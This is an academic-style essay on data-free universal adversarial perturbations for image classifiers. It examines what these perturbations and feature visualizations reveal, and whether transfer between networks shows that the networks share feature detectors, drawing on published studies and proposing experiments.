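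The tables in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* give the rate for VGG-19 as 72.84% in one place and 69.45% in another. The lower figure is the rate for VGG-19's perturbation on VGG-16, so it is probably a copying error. The paper also gives 29.78% for Fast Feature Fool on ResNet-152, so Zhang and colleagues may have taken that figure from this paper rather than confused the method with GD-UAP.

Class impressions can also be made using several networks at once. In one experiment, the search maximized a class's average score in CaffeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and the generator then learned to fool all three. Its perturbations changed 68.52% of labels on three other networks, compared with 52% to 61% for generators trained on only one of the original three. Both stages used all three networks, so the shared impressions may not explain the whole gain.

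The generator also shows that perturbations that look different can fool the same network. Gradually changing the generator's random input for ResNet-152 changed the perturbation smoothly, while the fooling rate stayed about the same. A single perturbation therefore can't reveal everything that makes the network vulnerable, although this generator was rewarded for producing varied perturbations. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) later applied a similar two-stage method to small networks trained on digits, clothing and tiny photographs, using another kind of image extracted from the network.

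### How much do visualizations tell people?

If universal perturbations are like blurred feature visualizations, it matters how informative feature visualizations are. Google Research argues that optimization can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. For example, the photographs that excite a unit might all show dogs' faces when the unit responds only to the eyes. It also says that feature visualization alone will never give a complete understanding.

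*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) tested how well feature visualizations help people predict what excites a channel. Participants saw images that excite a particular channel and then chose which of two photographs would excite it more. With synthetic visualizations they were right 82% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs that strongly excite the channel, they were more accurate, faster and more confident. When they had only one reference image, they were right 65% of the time with a synthetic one, again less often than with a photograph.

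Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim about causes more directly. They made two copies of each photograph that strongly excited a channel in GoogLeNet. In one copy, they covered the square of 90 by 90 pixels that reduced the activation most when hidden, and in the other, the square that reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to eyes should pick the copy in which the eyes are visible.

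The experiment had 323 online participants and two experts. Accuracy was about 68% with nine synthetic visualizations, 66% to 67% with other references such as ordinary or partly blurred photographs, and 60% with no reference images. The visualizations helped a little, but there was no evidence that they show causes better than the other references. Universal perturbations would probably help people even less in such a task, because they mix many channels and nothing in the search makes them legible.

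### Can a visualization be unrelated to how a network treats photographs?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that it can, by building networks with misleading visualizations. In one example they wanted a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a doughnut. They took an existing feather unit F and a doughnut unit D, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The wiring amounts to

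B = ReLU( D − k × E )

C = ReLU( F − k × (1 − E) )

A = ReLU( B + C )

where k is a large number, such as 100. For a photograph E is 1, so B is zero and A copies the feather unit. During feature visualization E is 0, so C is zero and A copies the doughnut unit. When they did this for every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer, they could rearrange all the visualizations at will. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.15% to 68.74%.

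Another of their methods needs no classifier. It adds units that stay inactive for every training image and respond only to the unusually strong activations that visualizations produce. This made all 512 visualizations in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

A circuit like the first could also mislead a data-free search if someone built it into the convolutional layers. The classifier would probably treat the pattern alone as synthetic, so the search would excite units that play no part in recognizing photographs. The fooling rate would expose this problem because it is measured by adding the pattern to photographs. Feature visualization includes no such test. A high fooling rate shows that a perturbation affects how the network processes photographs, but not which features are responsible.

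Nobody had tampered with the network in Geirhos and colleagues' next experiment. They made visualizations for the classes in an ordinary GoogLeNet and compared the activations they caused in each layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. They measured similarity by rank correlation, r, and put it on a scale set by photographs:

similarity = ( r_visualization − r_different ) / ( r_same − r_different )

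Here r_same compares photographs of the same class and r_different compares photographs of different classes. A score of 1 would mean that a visualization of a cat resembles a photograph of a cat as closely as another cat photograph does. A score of 0 would mean that it resembles the cat photograph no more closely than a photograph of an aeroplane does. The score was roughly 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

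This resembles Zhang and colleagues' finding that a universal perturbation influences activations more than the photograph does in VGG-16's deep layers, but not in its first few. In both cases, an image can produce the deep activations of a class without the shallow activations that photographs of that class normally produce. The visualization result comes from one method applied to last-layer units in one network. It may not hold for visualizations of shallow channels, which have fewer layers before them where activations could differ from those of photographs.

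Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what can be inferred from any such picture. Feature visualization at best finds the inputs at which a function is highest and lowest. For example, x¹⁰ and x⁰·¹ both rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so they would have identical visualizations over that range. But at x = 0.5, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.93. Someone who knew only a function's highest and lowest points could do no better, in the worst case, than guess that its value elsewhere is halfway between the two extreme values.

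The proof applies to neural networks in general and to much simpler functions. An affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) with one input can be predicted from its extremes, because two points determine a straight line. With more inputs, the extremes are not enough, and an image has about 150,000 inputs. The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that visualizations of ordinary trained units are usually misleading. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualizations useful for exploration, and recommend checking any idea drawn from them with other methods, including looking at photographs that excite the same unit.

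## Do they show that different networks share feature detectors?

A data-free pattern made on one network often misleads others, which suggests that the networks have learned the same feature detectors. The argument runs as follows:

1. The search on network A produces a pattern that strongly excites some of A's detectors.
2. The response of those detectors changes A's labels.
3. The same pattern changes the labels of network B.
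4. The pattern must be exciting the same detectors in B, so B has them too.

The search is designed to find a pattern that strongly excites feature detectors in one network, A, and transfer tests show that the pattern also disrupts another network, B. The excitation plausibly explains why the pattern disrupts A, since patterns that excite VGG-16 more by themselves also tend to disturb its responses to photographs more. But these results don't show that A and B share feature detectors. The pattern might excite different detectors in B, or it might disturb B without exciting any particular detector.

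*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) proposes that the layer at which an attack transfers best is where a network's features stop reflecting the task and become specific to that network. But transfer also depends on how easily an attack can disrupt a layer. Shallow filters are similar in most networks, yet attacks on shallow layers transfer poorly, which Nakka and Salzmann attributed to those layers being harder to disrupt. The best layer for transfer therefore needn't be the last one that networks share.

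### How different detectors can respond to one pattern

Suppose an image is a long row of pixels. Network A has a filter that computes x₁ − x₂, the difference between neighbouring pixels, and network B has one that computes x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃. Each filter slides along the row, and its output passes through a ReLU.

| Row of pixels | Largest activation in A | Largest activation in B |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth shading: 9, 6, 3, 0, −3 | 3 | 0 |
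| Stripes: 10, −10, 10, −10, 10 | 20 | 40 |

Smooth shading activates A's filter at every position and B's filter at none, so the two detect different things. Yet with a budget of 10, the stripes give both filters the highest activation norm that any pattern can reach. A successful search on A would therefore find the stripes, which are also the best possible pattern for B. Geirhos and colleagues identified the same limit in feature visualization, where you can learn little about a function's other values from an input that maximizes it.

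The pattern could also make B misclassify a photograph through the combined effect of small changes in thousands of units, without strongly activating any one of them.

Transfer is evidence for shared detectors only if it is more likely between networks that share them than between networks that don't. That difference is hard to measure because any two networks that classify photographs well probably share at least some edge detectors. Other methods can test for shared detectors directly, without perturbations.

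### Moving layers from one network to another

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested whether one network could use another's features. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify the other half of the classes.

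A network trained normally on one half labelled 62.5% of validation images correctly. Replacing its first one or two layers with the other network's barely changed its accuracy. Replacing three lowered it slightly, and replacing four to seven lowered it more.

Part of this drop occurred because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and the new layers couldn't relearn how to work with the frozen ones. When Yosinski and colleagues froze a network's early layers and retrained the rest on the same classes, accuracy also fell, especially with four or five frozen layers. Losing this adaptation between layers caused most of the drop at layers three to five, while features specific to the original classes caused most of it at layers six and seven. Features also transferred less well when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones.

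The experiment shows that a network can use another network's detectors, but it doesn't show that the network would have learned them itself. There is more direct evidence that networks share first-layer detectors. Yosinski and colleagues note that networks trained on photographs nearly always learn first-layer filters for edges and blobs of colour, even when their training tasks differ. These filters are so common that researchers suspect a software bug when they find anything else.

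### Matching individual units

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared units directly. They trained four networks with the same AlexNet-like architecture on the same photographs, starting from different random weights. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. For unit i in one network and unit j in the same layer of another, they computed the correlation

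c_ij = E[ (Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Yⱼ − νⱼ) ] / (σᵢ τⱼ)

where Xᵢ and Yⱼ are the units' activations on ImageNet's validation images, μᵢ and νⱼ are their means, and σᵢ and τⱼ are their standard deviations. A correlation of 1 means that the two activations rise and fall together perfectly, whatever their scales.

Li and colleagues then found each unit's best match in the other network. In the first layer, the correlations between matched units ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. Every convolutional layer had some close matches and some units with no good counterpart. On average, the matches were best in the first of the five convolutional layers and worst in the fourth.

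A unit in one network can lack a counterpart in another even when both networks detect the same things. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces and another five. The two groups could carry the same information, but one-to-one matching would leave one unit unmatched. The researchers found evidence that networks often share such groups but split the information differently among the individual units.

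Differences between layers complicate the argument that networks share feature detectors because attacks transfer between them. Nakka and Salzmann's attacks transferred best when made using middle layers, but Li and colleagues found better one-to-one matches between units in the first and last convolutional layers than in the layers between. The two studies used different networks, so their results are only roughly comparable. If the same pattern holds more generally, transfer must depend on shared groups of units, or on something other than shared detectors.

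Highly correlated units can also detect different things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give the example of detectors for fur and for a dog's body, which would often respond to the same photographs. They argue that researchers should first work out what a feature responds to, then show that the same feature forms in many networks, and finally that similar weights connect it to other features.

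Olah and colleagues found the same two kinds of feature detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), VGG-19 and a ResNet. Curve detectors respond to curved edges, and high-low frequency detectors respond to boundaries between finely detailed and smooth areas. Both also form in networks trained to recognize scenes instead of objects. Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but they suspect that similar features form across networks in general.

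### Matching very different networks

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for matching units in eight models that differ in design and training. Some learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone, and three were image generators. They compared units from any layer and kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. This typically left around 50 shared concepts, including outlines, shading, the colour red, and parts of objects.

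That number is small, given that ResNet-50 alone has more than 20,000 channels. But the test was strict when it required a match in several models at once, and one concept could include several units.

Two of the models were vision transformers, so convolutional networks and transformers can have matching units. Yet TRM-UAP's and PSP-UAP's patterns transferred poorly from a convolutional network to the transformer DeiT3. Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that two networks share no detectors.

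Larger models share more units but a smaller proportion of them. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched units in vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The number of matches was roughly proportional to

N^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.7

where N is the number of units in each model. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matches, so the proportion that match falls by 60%.

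The researchers also checked that matching units don't arise by chance. Untrained networks produced few matches, and trained networks also produced few when one network's activations were shuffled so that they no longer lined up with the other's responses to the same image positions. The matches therefore depend on training and on what the images show.

### Finding shared concepts directly

Matching single units can miss shared features, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things and one feature may involve many units. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. It describes a layer's activations using a few active concepts from a large dictionary. Researchers usually train one for each network, but Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single one for three vision transformers:

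Z = TopK( Wᵢ(Aᵢ − bᵢ) )

Âⱼ = Z Dⱼ

Aᵢ is the list of activations in network i, and Wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so Z lists the active concepts. Dⱼ converts Z into Âⱼ, an estimate of the activations in network j.

At each training step, the autoencoder computes Z from one network's activations and uses it to reconstruct the activations of all three. A concept is therefore most useful if it has the same meaning in every network. DINOv2 was trained on images without labels, SigLIP on images with captions, and the third network, which Thasarathan and colleagues call ViT, on classifying ImageNet photographs.

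More than 1,000 of the dictionary's 6,144 concepts were active about equally often in all three networks. They weren't necessarily active for the same images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a concept active in one network was active in the other two for the same image patch. For roughly the 100 most important concepts, this happened 50% to 80% of the time. Overall, it happened 27% of the time for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. Some concepts appeared only in DINOv2, including converging perspective lines and tilted views.

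The method may exaggerate how much the networks share, because it rewards concepts that work for all three. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore compared the shared dictionary with those from autoencoders trained on each network separately. Only 23% of the shared dictionary's concepts had a close match in SigLIP's own dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in ViT's. They conclude that training on all three networks can reveal concepts that separate training misses. Some of the unmatched concepts could also be compromises that describe all three networks fairly well but aren't natural to any of them.

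When activation maximization was used to make a separate image for each network that excited the same concept, DINOv2's images showed some simple shapes and textures at a much larger scale than the other networks' images did. Two networks may therefore share a curve detector but respond best to curves of different sizes. A perturbation tuned to one network might then excite the other only weakly.

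Together, these studies give good evidence that vision networks share some detectors, especially for edges and colours, but also have many features that don't match closely. This conclusion doesn't depend on perturbations.

### Patterns made without any network

If a perturbation's transfer to other networks reveals what its source network has learned, a pattern made without a source network should not mislead many networks. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding the same checkerboard to every photograph. Their limit on the change to each pixel was 0.1 of the pixel range, or about 25 on the 0-255 scale, which is two and a half times the usual limit of 10.

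The table shows how many photographs each network still labelled correctly. For comparison, the last column gives the results of an attack that trains a substitute network on the full training set and uses it to compute a new perturbation for each photograph.

| Target network | Accuracy with checkerboard | Accuracy with substitute-network attack |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v2 | 2.3% | 27.0% |
| VGG-19 | 3.1% | 24.9% |
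| DenseNet | 14.0% | 27.1% |
| PNASNet | 26.3% | 51.8% |
| ResNet | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| Inception v3 | 34.5% | 51.1% |
| WRN | 39.3% | 33.9% |
| SENet | 50.5% | 43.7% |
| Average | 25.3% | 36.2% |

The checkerboard did more damage on five of the eight networks. Simple stripes also reduced average accuracy, to 32.3% when vertical and 35.9% when horizontal. Random noise with the same budget left it at 67.3%, so the arrangement of the pixel changes matters a lot.

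The checkerboard also disrupts networks that do tasks other than classification. It cut the average precision of Faster R-CNN, which locates objects, from 37.0% to 18.3%. For DeepLabV3, which labels every pixel, it reduced the overlap between the predicted and correct regions from 67.4% to 20.3%.

A checkerboard can therefore mislead many networks without containing any information about what a particular network has learned. So if a pattern made from A also misleads B, that is weak evidence that B shares A's specific detectors. The networks may still have something in common. A checkerboard consists of regularly spaced edges, and nearly every vision network learns edge filters, so the pattern may work because these filters are so common.

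The larger budget limits the comparison with data-free perturbations. PSP-UAP's transfer rate rises steeply with the budget, so a checkerboard would probably be much weaker at a budget of 10. At that budget, Tsuzuku and Sato's single waves changed fewer labels than PSP-UAP's patterns did in transfer tests on older networks. A fairer measure of what the source network contributes would be

extra transfer = R(A→B) − R(checkerboard→B)

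where each R is a fooling rate on the same photographs with the same budget. The best of several simple patterns could replace the checkerboard.

Even this difference might not come from detectors that A and B share. The search on A could be better than a person at finding a texture that disrupts networks in general. If so, patterns made on other source networks should work about as well on B. An advantage specific to the pairing of A and B would be stronger evidence of shared detectors. PSP-UAP's transfer rates do depend partly on the pairing, but they don't show whether shared detectors are the reason.

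Small textures seem to account for much of a universal perturbation's effect. In *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used photographs to make a perturbation on ResNet-50. The network classified the perturbation as "coral", and its corners looked especially like coral. Replacing the perturbation's centre with four copies of a small coral-like piece raised the fooling rate from 80.3% to 84.3%, with no further optimization.

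This result led to the tiling method described earlier. Tiling improved transfer, even though a tile with a quarter of the image's width and height has only about 9,400 values to optimize, compared with 150,000 for the full image. The same perturbation may therefore mislead networks that share only a sensitivity to certain small textures, even if their detectors for larger parts and objects differ.

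### Are the patterns real features of photographs?

Networks might share these sensitivities because the textures help them classify photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples exploit "non-robust features", patterns that predict an image's class but that a small perturbation can reverse.

Suppose there are two classes, cats (y = 1) and dogs (y = −1), and φ(x) measures some fine texture in image x. The texture is useful for classification if

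E[ y × φ(x) ] > 0

and robustly useful if this remains true under the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min over δ of y × φ(x + δ) ] > 0

If φ is 2 for every cat and −2 for every dog, the first average is 2. If a perturbation can shift φ by 3 in either direction, the worst case is −1. The texture predicts the class perfectly in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can flip the sign of φ.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by slightly changing photographs so that a network gave them new, randomly chosen labels. They then trained a second network from scratch on the altered photographs with the new labels. Nearly all these labels look wrong to a person, yet the second network classified ordinary photographs much better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify the classes in ordinary photographs.

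*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that this explains transfer, because different networks learn the same features when those features are useful. That would support step 4 of the argument, but not every network necessarily learns a given useful feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) points out that many fine patterns may predict "dog" equally well, and different networks could learn different ones. It hypothesizes that robust features are more widely shared.

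In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran argued in reply to Ilyas and colleagues that some adversarial examples only exploit faults in a particular network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues also distinguish these from other adversarial examples in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They made perturbations designed to fool one network but not others with the same design and training. A new network trained on the perturbed images didn't learn to classify ordinary images.

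These perturbations were also fragile. Small rotations, crops and colour changes restored the original label in about 86% of cases. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their new label about 95% of the time under the same changes.

Crawford and colleagues use transfer to estimate how much a perturbation relies on features in the data. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and average the class probabilities that the copies give. Their score is

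score = JS( p(x), p(x + δ) ) / r

where p is the averaged list of probabilities and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two such lists differ. The divisor r is the average distance between clean images from the two classes involved. A score near 0 suggests a fault in one network, while a score near 1 means that the copies respond as if the perturbation had turned the image into one of the other class.

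A perturbation can score highly without containing a useful feature. A checkerboard that changed the labels of all the copies could score highly even if it resembled none of the classes. The copies might share a weakness that comes from their design or training. Such a weakness is another possible explanation for adversarial examples, besides faults in one network and features of photographs.

Universal perturbations seem to contain less information about classes than adversarial perturbations made separately for each image. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) repeated the training experiment with both kinds. Networks trained on images with universal perturbations reached at most 23.2% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 74.5% for networks trained on images with per-image perturbations.

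The difference may arise partly because the universal patterns repeat. If many training images with the same label contain an identical pattern, a network can memorize it without learning anything about how the class varies in photographs.

Data-free patterns could provide a different kind of evidence in this dispute because they come almost entirely from a network's weights. They are made by maximizing activations without using any image, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation depends on both a network and a photograph and is optimized to change the predicted class. If a data-free pattern helped a new network classify photographs, that would be strong evidence that the weights contained the useful information.

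The search rewards strong activations whatever label they favour, so it doesn't specifically select patterns that predict classes. The resulting pattern might combine textures that help predict classes with others that strongly activate the filters but rarely occur in photographs. A high fooling rate doesn't distinguish between their effects.

Repeating the training experiment with data-free patterns would require many different patterns for each class. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu's method could supply them, because it makes images of each class, called class impressions, from the network alone. Researchers could add faint class impressions to photographs of other classes, train a new network on the altered photographs, and test it on clean ones. As a control, they could repeat this with a set of arbitrary textures assigned to each class. If the network trained with class impressions did better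 on the clean photographs, the impressions would contain information about real photographs.

### Experiments that could settle the question

To find out whether shared detectors cause transfer, researchers would have to look at individual units in both networks. They could begin by matching the units of A and B using ordinary photographs, then make a data-free pattern on A and add it to new photographs. For each unit u, they could measure the disturbance

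d_u = E[ |f_u(x + δ) − f_u(x)| ] / σ_u

where f_u is the unit's activation and σ_u is its standard deviation on clean photographs. If A and B share the relevant detectors, the units that the pattern disturbs most in A should match the units it disturbs most in B.

The comparison would need a control. Universal perturbations generally disturb deep layers more than shallow ones, so even unrelated units could be disturbed similarly if they were at similar depths. Randomly re-pairing units within the same layers would show how much of the similarity comes from depth alone.

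This test could also show whether matched units detect the same thing. A fur detector and a dog-body detector might respond similarly to photographs, but a faint texture without a dog could activate only one of them. Data-free patterns may therefore be more useful for checking proposed matches than for finding shared detectors.

A stronger test would undo the disturbance in B's matched units. Researchers could run the clean photograph through B, save those units' activations, and put them back while B processes the perturbed photograph. They should also do this for an equal number of similarly disturbed unmatched units in the same layers. Suppose the pattern changes 70% of B's labels. If the rate falls to 25% after restoring the matched units but only to 60% after restoring the others, shared detectors account for much of the effect. If restoring either group reduces it to 45%, the matched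 units have no special role.

Restoring clean activations is better than silencing the units by setting them to zero, because silencing could change labels even without a perturbation. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues silenced 2,672 of the 36,864 units they examined in a small language model, choosing those that matched units in another model. The model's predictions worsened much more than when they silenced the same number of unmatched units in the same layers.

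Researchers could also change which units the search excites. They could make one pattern by maximizing only the units in A that have a match in B, and another by maximizing only those that don't. They would adjust the two patterns to have the same fooling rate on A and then compare them on B. If the first transferred much better, shared detectors would probably be important. If both transferred equally well, matching units would not be necessary for transfer. They would still have to check which units each pattern excited, because a search aimed at unmatched deep units may also excite matched units in earlier layers.

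The papers on GD-UAP, TRM-UAP and PSP-UAP measure transfer by counting changed labels, which can't distinguish these possibilities. Combining two existing techniques would test step 4 directly. Li and colleagues matched units between networks, and Borkar and colleagues restored clean activations in half of a network's first-layer filters.
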